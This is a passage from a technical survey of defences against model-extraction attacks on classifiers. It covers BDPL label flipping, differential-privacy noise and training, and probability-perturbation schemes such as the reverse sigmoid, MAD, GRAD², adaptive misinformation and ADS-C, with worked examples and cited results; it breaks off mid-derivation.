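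Xian and colleagues interpret the same 2019 curves as less favourable to the attacker. With 1,000 queries, the service's answers were right about 90% of the time and the copy matched the target about 62% of the time. By 20,000 queries, both figures had moved towards 80%. They offer a theorem to explain why the figures converge. Suppose the service answers at random in a region that contains 40% of the queries, and a second model fits those answers as well as the target does but gives the opposite label everywhere in that region. The attacker cannot tell which of the two is the target and has to guess, so the copy is wrong on 20% of inputs on average, the same error rate as the service's answers.

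The theorem requires an exactly even coin, which BDPL has only at ε = 0. At ε = 0.01, the true model fits the answers slightly better than its opposite, and with enough queries the attacker can tell them apart. Xian and colleagues give the flip probability at this setting as 0.48, but the formula gives 0.465. The second model must also be one that the owner could have trained. Logistic regression cannot produce it, because a model with one straight boundary cannot reverse the labels in a strip around the true model's boundary and leave the rest unchanged.

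Yan and colleagues also tested an attack that averages out the noise. It chooses a set of independent queries and sends each one repeatedly, doubling the number of repetitions until the average answer is precise enough. They tested it against BDPL with Δ = 1/8 and ε = 1 on four small datasets, including Mushrooms. The copies agreed with the target on more than 80% of test inputs, close to the agreement without protection. Oliynyk and colleagues write that this attack "broke" BDPL.

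That conclusion is too strong. At ε = 1, the layer returns the true label 84% of the time even inside the zone, compared with 53.5% in the original experiments, so the protection is far weaker. The attack also repeats identical queries, which BDPL's cache is meant to stop, and Yan and colleagues don't discuss the cache. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* describes the result more carefully, as a failure of BDPL without caching. An attacker could try to evade the cache with near-copies, but Yan and colleagues did not test this.

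Yan and colleagues propose lowering ε, which adds more noise, as a customer learns more. A monitor estimates how much the customer has learned by comparing their queries and the service's answers with the target's training data. Against the researchers' own attack, this kept the copies' accuracy between 50% and 60%. The protected service's accuracy ranged from about 84% to 96%, depending on the starting value of ε. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the defense slows the attack but doesn't eliminate it, and they leave attackers who split the work between several accounts to future research.

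## Does differential privacy stop an attacker who reads the whole vector?

There is no good evidence so far that differential privacy stops an attacker who reads the whole vector, and the reason depends on where the owner adds the noise. The owner can return a randomised label with the true vector, return only a randomised label, add noise to the vector itself, or train the target model with differential privacy.

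### A randomised label next to the true vector

BDPL, the layer that randomly flips labels near the decision boundary, guarantees protection only for labels. If a service used it but still returned the original probabilities, an attacker could use them to undo the flips immediately.

In the loan example, the borrower with a debt of $17,750 and an income of $10,000 has a 0.48 probability of default. The vector is (0.52, 0.48) for "will repay" and "will default", and the borrower is close enough to the boundary for the layer to randomise the label. If the layer returns "will default", the vector still gives "will repay" the larger probability, so the attacker knows the model's original label. The attacker can also calculate the log-odds of default, log(0.48/0.52) = −0.08, as precisely as without the defence.

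The attacker needs only two more borrowers in the protected zone to recover the model. Raising the debt to $18,500 gives a probability of 0.4950 and log-odds of −0.02. The extra 0.075 units of debt added 0.06 to the log-odds, so the weight on debt is 0.8. Raising the income to $10,200 instead gives 0.4775 and −0.09, so the weight on income is −0.5. Any of the three equations then gives b = −1. The flips don't affect this calculation, and they help the attacker a little, because a label that contradicts its vector shows that the input is in the zone.

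The service could swap the two probabilities whenever it flips the label, so that the customer receives "will default" with (0.48, 0.52). The attacker would then not know whether the log-odds were −0.08 or 0.08. But the layer changes nothing outside the zone, and the three invented borrowers in the original equation-solving example are all at least $2,500 of debt away from the boundary, twice the zone's width of $1,250. The service would return their exact probabilities, and the attacker could calculate the whole model from these.

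Flipping the label gives no protection against a full-vector attack if the service still returns the true vector. Swapping the probabilities as well could hide some detail near the boundary of a deep network, where its behaviour is harder to infer from its behaviour elsewhere. The swap would not protect a regression model.

### A randomised label and no vector

If the service returns only the randomised label, the attacker loses the probabilities and also receives some flipped labels. Losing the probabilities can matter more. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the agreement of Pal and colleagues' copies by 13 points, while BDPL's flips caused a drop of at most 2.7 points in separate tests by Zheng and colleagues. On MNIST, the two effects were about equal.

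In *QUEEN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much hiding the vector hinders an attacker with a larger budget. They sent 50,000 public photographs to each of four image classifiers and trained copies on the answers. Copies trained only on labels were 4 to 12 points less accurate than copies trained on full vectors. For 200 bird species, accuracy was 80.79% with full vectors and 73.11% with labels alone. Atli and colleagues had found a much larger drop for the same species, from 54.8% to 18.0%, so the effect varies greatly with the attacker's methods.

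Some attacks recovered part of the loss. One sends several altered versions of each photograph and averages the labels to get a rough estimate of the missing probabilities. This raised the accuracy of the copied bird model from 73.11% to 76.51%.

The flips matter only if the attacker's queries fall in the protected zone, because every answer outside it is the true label. Nobody seems to have counted how often public photographs fall there, but the results from Zheng and colleagues imply an upper limit. In their tests with ActiveThief, the layer left over 90% of labels unflipped, and at the ε they used, it flips 46.5% of labels in the zone. So at most about 22% of the queries fell in the zone (0.10/0.465). One of these tests used the selection rule that favours images near the substitute's boundary. An attacker who picks photographs at random should hit the zone less often.

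Even inside the zone, an attacker can find the boundary with enough queries. Xian and colleagues consider a service that flips each label with a probability that may depend on the input but is always below one half. They prove that with unlimited queries, the copy that makes the fewest errors on the noisy labels matches the target exactly, provided that the attacker's type of model can represent the target. The result applies to BDPL at every ε above zero, but it does not establish how many queries the attacker needs, and that number could be very large for a deep network.

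Randomised labels are most useful when the target has many classes, the service strictly limits queries, and the attacker needs to know exactly where the boundary runs. Most customers would also have to manage without scores. An owner should try returning unmodified labels first, because randomly flipping them adds more wrong answers and may reduce the copy's agreement with the target by only a few points.

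### Adding noise to the probabilities

An owner who has to return probabilities can add noise to them. The standard method is the Laplace mechanism, which draws noise for each number from a Laplace distribution. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The scale of the noise is

b = s / ε

where s is the sensitivity, the largest total change in the numbers that a change in the protected item could cause. The likelihood of noise of size t is proportional to exp(−t/b). If the true numbers change by a total of at most s, the likelihood of any given output changes by a factor of at most exp(s/b), which equals exp(ε), as the definition of differential privacy requires.

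If the protected item is the vector itself, s is 2, because going from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) changes two entries by 1 each. Take the product review from the first section, with probabilities of 0.8668 for positive, 0.1173 for neutral and 0.0159 for negative. The table shows how often "positive" would still have the largest number after the service added noise:

| ε | Noise scale b | "Positive" still largest |
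|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 36% |
| 2 | 1 | 54% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 91% |

At ε = 0.25, the vector has strong formal protection, but the answer is almost useless because it is little more accurate than a random guess, which would be right 33% of the time. At ε = 8, the answer is usually right, but the guarantee allows an output to be nearly 3,000 times as likely under one vector as under another.

The noisy numbers also need repair, because they rarely form a valid probability vector. Noise of −0.20, 0.31 and −0.12, which is ordinary at ε = 8, would turn the review's vector into (0.6668, 0.4273, −0.1041). The service can replace the negative number with zero and divide by the new total, which gives (0.61, 0.39, 0). This does not weaken the guarantee, because no calculation that uses only a differentially private output can make it less private. But it distorts small probabilities, because noise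 can still raise them by any amount but can now lower them only to zero. Before the division, an entry of 0.0159 would average about 0.13. An attacker who knows the noise distribution can calculate this effect and correct for it.

### Why training averages out the noise

Before any such repair, the noise averages zero. The attacker minimises a cross-entropy that multiplies each returned probability by a number that depends only on the substitute, so the noise does not change the average loss or gradient. It makes individual gradients vary more, so the attacker needs more queries, but it does not bias the copy towards wrong answers.

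Against a simple model, the attacker can also repeat queries and average the answers, as in the attack by Yan and colleagues. Their attacker decides how many repetitions are enough by testing whether the noise is Laplace or normal and calculating a confidence interval for each true answer.

The cost is easy to estimate for the loan model. With two classes, the service needs to add noise to only one probability, so s is 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. To reduce the standard error of the average to 0.01, the attacker needs

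(√2 / 0.01ε)² = 20,000 / ε²

answers for each borrower. At ε = 1, that makes 60,000 answers for three borrowers, or $30 at the 2016 price. At ε = 0.1, it makes 6 million answers, or $3,000. But an honest customer, who asks once, would then get a probability with a typical error of 14, on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise that makes copying even moderately expensive would make the service useless. Storing answers would stop exact repeats, but near-copies could get around that, as they can with BDPL.

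### How the privacy budget grows

Whether the epsilons of separate answers add up depends on what is being protected. If it is the vector for one input, answers about other inputs do not add to that vector's epsilon. An attacker could send 30,000 different photographs at ε = 0.1 each, and the guarantee for each vector would still be 0.1. As in the survey about taxes, the noise would not hide the overall pattern, which is what the attacker wants to copy.

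If the protected item is the whole model, every answer depends on it and the epsilons do add up. Under the simplest rule, known as basic composition, k answers at ε each give a total of kε, so 30,000 answers at 0.1 give 3,000. That would allow a set of answers to be exp(3,000) times as likely under one model as under another, a number with about 1,300 digits. A tighter rule, advanced composition, accepts a small probability δ that the guarantee fails:

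ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(exp(ε) − 1)

With δ at 1 in 100,000, the total privacy loss, ε, is still about 400. Keeping the total at 1 across 30,000 answers would limit each answer to an ε of about 0.001, and the noise added to each probability vector would have a scale of about 1,700.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest a less ambitious guarantee, which would apply differential privacy to the model's parameters so that a query would not let an attacker distinguish between two models with very similar parameters. They leave open how this would work and how large a privacy budget it would need.

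In the loan model, changing the constant from −1 to −1.1 lowers the probability of default from 0.2689 to 0.2497 for a borrower with no debt or income. Noise with a scale of 0.25 would hide this difference in a single answer, but it would give the bank a typical error of 0.35. An attacker who collected about 1,400 answers for 70 cents could still tell the two models apart by two standard errors.

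### What happened when researchers tested noisy outputs

Karmakar and Basu tested Laplace noise as a defense against Marich, their attack that selects informative inputs from public data. The target was a logistic regression model that classified MNIST digits. When the attacker sent handwritten letters, the copies were around 10% less accurate at ε = 2 and ε = 8, and much worse at ε = 0.25. When the attacker sent CIFAR-10 photographs, noise at ε = 8 had practically no effect on the copies' accuracy, but accuracy fell steeply at ε = 2 and ε = 0.25.

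Marich trains only on labels, so the noise can affect it only by changing the predicted class. The test therefore does not show how well an attacker who reads the full vector would do. It also gives little support to the formal guarantee. In the main experiments, Marich sent 1,863 letters as queries to this kind of target, and at ε = 0.25 per answer, that many answers add up to a total ε of about 466 for the model. The protection at this setting came from noise large enough to spoil individual answers, which would spoil them for honest customers too. Karmakar and Basu report the accuracy of the copies but not of the noisy service.

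Chen and colleagues did test attackers who read the whole vector. As a baseline for their own defence, they perturbed the vectors using the exponential mechanism with ε = 1. This mechanism chooses an output at random, with a probability proportional to

exp(εu / 2s)

where u is a score for how well an output fits the true answer, and s is the most that a change in the protected item could alter this score. The table shows the accuracy of copies trained with 50,000 public photographs. The "best attack" columns give the highest accuracy among seven attacks, some of which try to reconstruct the original vectors:

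| Target's task | No defence | Noise, training on the noisy vectors | Noise, training on their top labels | Noise, best attack | Only labels returned, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 87.42% | 66.15% | 83.78% | 86.43% | 85.24% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 66.74% | 48.14% | 54.47% | 62.66% | 61.43% |
| Bird species (CUB200) | 80.79% | 71.47% | 73.11% | 77.57% | 76.51% |
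| Everyday objects (Caltech256) | 83.57% | 69.74% | 72.98% | 76.14% | 76.04% |

An attacker who trained directly on the noisy vectors lost 9 to 21 points, but in every case could do better by keeping only the most probable class from each vector. The best attacks did better still, and on CIFAR-10 they came within a point of a copy made without any defence.

Returning only labels was slightly more effective than adding noise against the best attack on all four tasks. The differences are only 0.1 to 1.2 points and may be due to chance, since Chen and colleagues give no margins of error. Still, the noise offered no more protection than leaving out the probabilities.

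Averaging did not always remove this noise. The attack that combines answers for several altered versions of each photograph reached 66.76% on CIFAR-10, hardly better than direct training. Another averaging attack gained 4 to 8 points on the other three tasks. The noise may not have averaged to zero, in which case collecting more answers would not be enough and the attacker would have to model the noise.

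It is also unclear what this baseline's guarantee covers. The service was exactly as accurate with the noise as without it, and so were copies trained on the top labels. The noise apparently never changed the most probable class, but a mechanism that protected the whole vector would sometimes have to. For example, if the exponential mechanism chose a label for the product review at ε = 1, using the probabilities as scores, it would pick "positive" only 43% of the time. The guarantee must therefore cover something narrower than the vector, and it cannot hide the predicted label.

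The noise was most effective against an attack that alters a starting set of 1,000 images instead of sending natural photographs. For bird species, the best version of this attack reached 64.23% accuracy without a defence and 36.48% with the noise. Returning only labels again did slightly better, limiting the attack to 33.18%.

Adding noise to the vector can help if customers need some indication of confidence and the likely attacker trains on the service's outputs as they are. It is a poor defence against an attacker who keeps only the top label or corrects for the noise. If customers can do without the probabilities, hiding them protects the model about as well and is much simpler.

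### Spending the budget more carefully

A service with a fixed ε adds as much noise to a customer's first answer as to the ten-thousandth. The monitoring-based defence by Yan and colleagues, which lowers ε as a customer learns more, avoids this. The owner chooses a total budget and a limit L_max on how much a customer may learn. For query i, the service spends

εᵢ = √(p(L_max − Lᵢ)), where p = 9ε² / (4L_max³)

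Here ε is the remaining budget and Lᵢ is an estimate of what the customer has learned. With a limit of 10 and a total budget of 6.67, values that Yan and colleagues use as an illustration, the first query gets an εᵢ of 1. If the customer learned one unit from each query, the tenth would get only 0.11. The service subtracts every εᵢ from the budget and answers only while some remains, so the total cannot exceed the amount the owner chose. This accounts for composition, which using a fixed ε for each query does not.

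The mechanism depends on estimating Lᵢ well. The monitor measures how strongly each query and its answer correlate with the target's training records, then subtracts what earlier queries revealed. In one test on a spam filter, it estimated that the attacker had extracted 60.74% of the model when the copy agreed with the target on 69.90% of test inputs. Later it estimated 82.38% when agreement was 89.94%. An older monitor's estimates were much further off, at 29.47% and 60.04%.

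Comparing queries with the training data could work badly against an attacker who sends public natural data. Photographs of buses and furniture would probably correlate weakly with the training images of a bird classifier, so the monitor's estimate of how much the attacker was learning might be too low. An honest customer who sent bird photographs would look more suspicious and get noisier answers. Yan and colleagues tested only small tabular datasets with up to 112 features, and they report that the defence performs less well on high-dimensional models.

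A limited privacy budget also has to cover many queries. In tests of BDPL's service quality, a default budget of 1 had to cover 20,000 queries, an average ε of 0.00005 per query. BDPL can operate with such a small ε because it leaves labels outside the zone unchanged. At the same ε, Laplace noise on a whole probability vector would have a scale of 40,000.

*Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* protects linear and logistic regression with normally distributed noise, and also varies the budget and the noise between queries. These adaptive budgets best suit simple models whose customers each need few answers and cannot easily open extra accounts. They are unlikely to suit an image service that returns thousands of probability vectors to each customer.

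### Training the target with differential privacy

An owner can train the target with differential privacy instead of changing its answers. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how much any one record can influence the model at each training step, then adds noise to the combined update. The finished model therefore depends very little on any single record.

This guarantee does not weaken as customers send queries, because the model that answers them is already differentially private. Nothing anyone calculates from the answers can reveal more about a training record, by the same principle that lets a service repair a noisy vector. An attacker can send 30,000 queries or 30 million without using up any more of the record's privacy budget.

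The finished model is fixed, and the service returns its exact probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues give an extreme example, a training method that ignores the data and sets every parameter of a logistic regression model to zero. This protects the training records perfectly because the model does not depend on them, but an attacker can still find all the parameters by solving equations. In the loan example, every borrower would have a 0.5 probability of default, and three queries would show that both weights and the constant were zero.

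Karmakar and Basu tested the defence on logistic regression models trained on MNIST, with ε between 0.2 and 2 and δ at 1 in 100,000. The Marich attack's copies of these models were only 2.3% to 7.4% less accurate than its copy of a model trained without differential privacy. This loss may not mean that the private models were harder to copy, because the noise in DP-SGD often makes a model less accurate, and a faithful copy would be less accurate too. Measuring how often each copy agrees with its target would separate the two effects. The attack used only labels. An attacker who also read the exact probabilities would have more information, because the service adds no noise to its answers under this defence.

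The best reason to train with differential privacy is that it limits what a copy of the model can reveal about the training data. At ε = 0.2, an observer who starts out 50% sure that a record is in the training set can become at most 55% sure, apart from a small allowance for δ. This limit applies whether an attacker queries the service or studies a copy.

Without such training, a copy can reveal nearly as much about the training records as the original. Karmakar and Basu ran a membership inference attack on an unprotected digit classifier and on a copy made with 1,863 queries. The attack was right 87.99% of the time on the original and 84.47% on the copy. These rates probably exaggerate the danger, because the records outside the training set were handwritten letters, which are easy to tell apart from digits. A hospital that trains on patient records still has good reason to use differential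 privacy, but it should not expect its model to be much harder to copy.

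## Can the probabilities be altered so that they mislead a copier?

Random noise largely averages out during training, so an owner may prefer to calculate changes that consistently work against the copier. The best of these schemes seriously damage a substitute trained on the returned vectors as they are, but do much less damage to one trained only on the top-1 labels. They also give honest customers probabilities that are less useful or plainly misleading.

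### The defender's problem

Suppose the target computes the probability vector y and the service returns an altered vector ỹ. The owner wants to make the substitute trained on these answers as inaccurate as possible, subject to some conditions:

ỹₖ ≥ 0 for every class k, and Σₖ ỹₖ = 1

Σₖ |ỹₖ − yₖ| ≤ B

arg maxₖ ỹₖ = arg maxₖ yₖ (in some schemes)

The first line requires the altered answer to remain a valid probability vector. The second limits the total change to B, which can range from 0 to 2 and is twice the total variation distance from the first section. The third keeps the top-1 label unchanged.

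An exact solution would require the owner to train a new substitute for every possible set of answers, without knowing the attacker's inputs or type of model. Each scheme therefore targets a quantity that the service can calculate one query at a time, rather than the substitute's accuracy.

The label condition protects honest customers from wrong labels, but it also limits the defence. An attacker who keeps only the top-1 label gets the same training data whether or not the service is defended. Against that attacker, a scheme that preserves every label works no better than returning labels alone. Such a scheme is worth using only if some attackers use the probabilities, or if customers find altered probabilities more useful than none.

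Customers who use the probabilities need them to be calibrated, which means, for example, that about 90% of answers with a score of 0.9 should be correct. Altering the probabilities can ruin calibration even if every label stays the same.

### Making different probabilities look alike

The earliest of these schemes is the reverse sigmoid, which Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, designed as an extra layer on top of a finished model. It changes each probability separately:

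ỹⱼ = a × (yⱼ − β(s(γ s⁻¹(yⱼ)) − 1/2))

Here s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, s⁻¹(y) = log(y/(1 − y)) is its inverse, and a rescales the results to sum to one. The owner chooses β, which sets the size of the change, and γ, which sets its shape. The formula lowers probabilities above one half and raises those below it, the smallest ones most.

For the product review with probabilities of 0.8668 for positive, 0.1173 for neutral and 0.0159 for negative, the service would return about 0.64, 0.18 and 0.18 if β = 1 and γ = 0.2. The label is still positive, but neutral, which was about seven times as probable as negative, now appears about as likely. An attacker cannot simply reverse the formula, because different original probabilities can give the same output. For example, 0.016 and 0.106 both become 0.211 before rescaling.

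Lee and colleagues allowed an attacker 19,200 queries. The defence lowered the copy's agreement with the target from 82% to 40% on CIFAR-10 and from 84% to 60% on IMDB film reviews. But a copy trained only on the defended CIFAR-10 model's labels reached 78% agreement. An attacker with undefended probabilities would have needed 4,800 queries to reach that level, so the defence quadrupled the number of queries needed. Image services charged around $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries at the time, so the extra queries would have cost about $14 to $144.

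The scheme is meant to preserve the predicted label, but the defended CIFAR-10 model gave the original label only 85% of the time, though its accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%. The label is least likely to change when one class has a much higher probability than the others.

The probabilities change much more. On MNIST, the average error was 0.17 per class, which adds up to about 1.7 across the ten classes, out of a possible 2. With this defence, customers who need to know how sure the model is get distorted probabilities on almost every query.

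### Turning the attacker's training around

Prediction poisoning targets the attacker's training directly. When a substitute f trains on one answer, its parameters move in the direction

u = Σₖ yₖ ∇log f(x)ₖ

where ∇log f(x)ₖ is the direction that most quickly makes class k more probable. The returned probabilities decide how much weight each direction gets. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, choose an altered vector whose direction, a, makes the largest possible angle with u:

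maximise ‖a/‖a‖ − u/‖u‖‖² = 2(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between them. They call the method MAD, for maximizing angular deviation. It first tries putting all the probability on each class in turn and picks the class that gives the largest angle. It then mixes that extreme answer with the true one, in a proportion that respects the limit B.

The service has no access to the attacker's substitute, so it calculates these directions on a stand-in network. Orekondy and colleagues got the best results from an untrained stand-in with random weights.

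Gradient redirection, by Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, replaces the angle with an easier target. The owner picks a direction z in which to push the substitute's parameters and solves

maximise a · z, where a = Σₖ ỹₖ ∇log f(x)ₖ

under the same limit on total change. Each class now has a fixed value, ∇log f(x)ₖ · z, so the best answer is easy to find. The service moves up to B/2 of probability to the most valuable class, taking it from the least valuable class first and then from the next if that runs out. Mazeika and colleagues prove that this is optimal. They also calculate all the values together, at a cost of roughly three extra runs of the stand-in network, while MAD needs a separate gradient for every class.

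The table applies both methods to the product review with B = 0.8. It assumes that the owner knows the substitute's current guess, and it looks only at the three logits instead of millions of parameters. For gradient redirection, z is the opposite of the direction in which honest training would move the logits:

| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's true answer | 0.8668 | 0.1173 | 0.0159 |
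| Substitute's current guess | 0.6000 | 0.1000 | 0.3000 |
| Answer after MAD | 0.5145 | 0.0696 | 0.4159 |
| Answer after gradient redirection | 0.4668 | 0.1173 | 0.4159 |

Training on the true answer would correctly make the substitute raise its probability for "positive" and lower its probability for "negative". Training on either altered answer makes it lower "positive" and raise "negative", even though both answers still rank "positive" first. MAD turns the update 168 degrees from the direction the true answer would give.

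A real network's training updates are harder to reverse. Orekondy and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 substitute and measured the angle between the updates produced by the original and altered probabilities. Even when the defender knew the substitute's exact parameters, a total change of about 1 in the probabilities produced an average angle of only 24.9 degrees. The angle passed 90 degrees, where training starts to make the substitute worse, only when they allowed the maximum change of 2. At settings that an owner could tolerate, the alterations mostly slow the substitute's learning.

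Altering the probabilities can still be effective. Against Knockoff Nets, an attack that trains a copy on the service's answers for public photographs, MAD lowered the copy's accuracy on MNIST from 99.1% to 69.8% and the service's accuracy by less than one point. On a task with 200 bird species, it lowered the copy's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9% and the service's by two points.

Both results come from the version of MAD that may change labels. Another version, MAD-argmax, must keep the top-1 label the same. When Orekondy and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 copy on labels alone, it recovered almost all of its undefended accuracy under MAD-argmax but was still 9 points worse under ordinary MAD. That difference comes from the wrong labels, which honest customers also receive. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) also notes that label-only copying defeats the reverse sigmoid and that MAD sacrifices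 accuracy for honest users.

### How much change does it take?

Alterations for different queries can also cancel out, as noise does. Mazeika and colleagues avoid this in their full defence, GRAD², by using the same z for every query. The direction they use, which raises every parameter equally, is arbitrary, but keeping it fixed makes the effects of the alterations add up. They also train the stand-in network on the attacker's own queries, which helps the defence in tests but would be difficult in practice because the owner would first have to know which queries came from the attacker.

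The next table shows the copies' error rates when the attacker sent photographs of the same kinds of objects as the target's task. The last three columns give the results for different average total changes:

| Target's task | No defence | Change of 0.1 | Change of 0.2 | Change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 9.0% | 9.5% | 10.1% | 15.5% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 35.5% | 36.5% | 37.7% | 44.1% |
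| Bird species (CUB200) | 40.3% | 41.8% | 44.6% | 55.6% |

A total change of 0.2 could lower the review's score for "positive" from 0.87 to 0.77. Many customers might accept that, but it raises the copier's error by only 1 to 4 points. A total change of 0.5 could lower the score to 0.62, and it raises the copier's error by 7 to 15 points. Customers therefore have to accept large errors in the probabilities before the copier's error rises much.

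The service's accuracy alone can fail to show how much a defense damages the probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a service can flatten all its probabilities by raising the temperature, which keeps every label but destroys much of the information. In their tests, the reverse sigmoid looked excellent when judged only by wrong labels, but its total change to the probabilities was so large that they left those results out of the comparison. Orekondy and colleagues saw the same problem on MNIST. With a total change of 1, the reverse sigmoid's answers had an average entropy of 3.02 bits, close to the 3.32 bits of a vector that gives all ten digits equal probability. MAD-argmax's answers averaged 1.79 bits.

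GRAD² remained fairly effective when the attacker trained on labels alone. At mild settings, copies trained this way made more errors than copies trained on the altered vectors, but they kept their accuracy better as the defence became more aggressive. Mazeika and colleagues also used the direction z to steer a substitute, of which they had full knowledge, into giving a chosen answer for a secret image. An owner could later use that answer as evidence of copying.

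### Misleading answers for unusual queries

The defences so far alter answers for everyone. Adaptive misinformation, by Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, tries to spare honest customers by changing only the answers to inputs unlike the target's training data. The service treats a low top probability, y_max, as a sign of such an input and returns

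ỹ = (1 − α)y + αm, where α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν(y_max − τ)))

Here τ is the threshold and m is the answer of a second network, the misinformation model. The owner trains this model to give low probability to the correct class. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, so α works almost like a switch. With τ = 0.9, the review's top probability of 0.8668 would make α practically 1, so the customer would receive the misinformation model's answer.

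The defense also trains the target to give every class the same probability on a collection of unrelated images, to widen the gap between ordinary and unusual inputs. The misinformation model is meant to reveal nothing about the true answer, whereas a mixture like MAD's still contains part of it.

On Flowers-17, a set of flower photographs in 17 classes, the copy was 14.3% accurate, compared with 63.6% under MAD. But at this setting, both defences lowered the service's own accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%. Kariyappa and Qureshi report that milder settings can lower a copy's accuracy by up to 40% while reducing accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%.

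Those averages can hide which customers are harmed. Honest customers with blurred photographs or ambiguous reviews are the most likely to get a deliberately wrong answer, and they most need to know that the model is unsure. The misinformation model may answer them with confidence instead.

The protection also depends on attackers sending unusual inputs. Mazeika and colleagues compared defences that each lowered the service's accuracy by one point. When attackers used general photographs to copy the bird classifier, their copies had 64.7% error under adaptive misinformation and 57.9% under GRAD². When they used bird photographs, the errors were almost equal, at 53.8% and 54.1%. For CIFAR-10, with photographs from the same ten classes, adaptive misinformation raised the copy's error only from 9.0% to 10.4%, while GRAD² raised it to 16.4%.

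*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* keeps the confidence switch but replaces the misinformation model with noise based on the reverse sigmoid. The owner therefore doesn't have to train and run a second network, which matters on small devices. The defense still treats low-confidence answers as safe to distort, so customers with difficult inputs again receive distorted probabilities.

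### Planning for the attacker's response

Most of these schemes assume that the attacker trains on ỹ directly. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, include a response in the problem. The service applies an alteration p to the true answers, and the attacker applies a recovery function r to what comes back:

Ỹ = p(Y), and then Ŷ = r(Ỹ)

The owner has to alter the probabilities so that even the attacker's best reconstruction of the originals is a poor basis for training. This is harder than misleading an attacker who uses the answers as given. ModelGuard uses information theory to limit what such a reconstruction can achieve. Tang and colleagues report that it protects better than earlier defences against attackers who adapt, with less loss of usefulness, though customers still receive altered probabilities.

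QUEEN, the defence by Chen and colleagues whose baseline experiments appeared in the previous section, combines alteration with monitoring. It measures how sensitive a query is from its position relative to the centre of its cluster in the target's internal feature space. When a customer's queries exceed a sensitivity threshold, the service alters the probabilities so that a substitute's training updates point the wrong way. Customers who stay below the threshold are unaffected, so the harm falls mainly on honest customers whose queries resemble an attacker's.

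MISLEADER builds the defence into the model, so the service doesn't have to alter each answer. Training balances two competing aims: keeping the model accurate on ordinary inputs and making simulated copies perform badly. The simulated attacker sends altered versions of the training images, and an ensemble of distilled models with different designs stands in for the attacker's unknown substitute. Customers still depend on a model trained partly to mislead, so the owner needs to check its calibration as well as its accuracy.

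### Asking a proxy student what would mislead it

*ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) adapts antidistillation sampling, a defence first designed for text from language models, to classifiers. The method identifies which wrong classes would harm a copier most, then limits how much the probabilities change for each input so that the top-1 label cannot change.

The owner first trains a small network, the proxy student, to stand in for the attacker's substitute. Let θ be the proxy's parameters and ℓ(θ) its average disagreement with the target's probability vectors on a set of held-out images. The gradient g = ∇ℓ(θ) is the direction of change in θ that increases this disagreement fastest.

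Now suppose that the proxy trained on one more input x and learned to make class k slightly more probable. Its parameters would move a small distance η along ∇log p(k | x; θ), and its disagreement with the target would change by about

η × g · ∇log p(k | x; θ)

If this number is positive, training the proxy to favour class k on this input would make it worse on other images, so the owner wants to give class k more probability.

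Calculating the gradient for every class and every query would be slow. But g · ∇log p is also the rate at which log p(k | x) rises as the parameters move along g, and the owner can measure that with two fixed copies of the proxy, one moved slightly forwards along g and one slightly backwards:

Δₖ = (log p(k | x; θ + hg) − log p(k | x; θ − hg)) / 2h

This is the finite-difference penalty, with h = 0.003 for the CIFAR datasets. For each query, the service runs the two small networks and compares their outputs. It then adds the penalty to the target's log-probabilities and applies softmax:

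ỹ = softmax(log y + λΔ)

The owner sets the penalty's strength, λ. On CIFAR-100, the penalty averaged −1.1 for the target's top class and reached an average of +5.6 for classes far down the ranking. The class with the largest boost was outside the target's top five for 98% of the inputs. The penalty therefore mainly changes the pattern of probabilities below the top class, which is the information a full-vector attacker wants.

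### Why overconfidence gets in the way

The penalty multiplies each probability by exp(λΔₖ) before rescaling, so it has little visible effect on a class whose probability is almost zero. Well-trained classifiers put almost everything on one class. Ullah and Khojasteh measured this for three targets, including one trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The margin in the last column is the log of the ratio between the top two probabilities:

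| Target's task | Median top probability | Median total for all other classes | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 5.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | over 0.99999 | 0.0000008 | 14.4 |

A margin of 14.4 means that the top class is about 1.8 million times as probable as the second. But for a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images, the top class was less than 50 times as probable as the second, and 9% to 13% of the inputs in the other two datasets had a margin below 1, which means a ratio below 2.7.

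Using the same penalty strength for all inputs therefore works badly. Below about λ = 0.2, the penalty had almost no effect on either CIFAR model or its copies. At λ = 0.5, it changed 26.1% of the labels on CIFAR-100, beginning with the least certain inputs, and the service lost 12.2 points of accuracy while the copy lost 5.9. At λ = 3, the service lost 64.0 points and the copy lost 43.1, which would leave few people willing to pay for the service or interested in copying it.

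Raising the temperature does not solve the problem. It gives the penalty more room to alter the probabilities, but it also shrinks the margins that keep the predicted labels from changing. Even without a penalty, a temperature of 4 made the CIFAR-100 copy 4.7 points more accurate, because the softer probabilities revealed differences between classes that the target's overconfidence had hidden.

### A separate limit for each input

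ADS-C gives every input the largest strength that leaves its label safe. Let t be the target's top class. For each rival class j, the service calculates the margin and the rate at which the penalty closes it:

gapⱼ = log yₜ − log yⱼ, and cⱼ = Δⱼ − Δₜ

If cⱼ is positive, class j would catch up at a strength of gapⱼ/cⱼ. The service stops slightly earlier, leaving a margin of m = 0.05:

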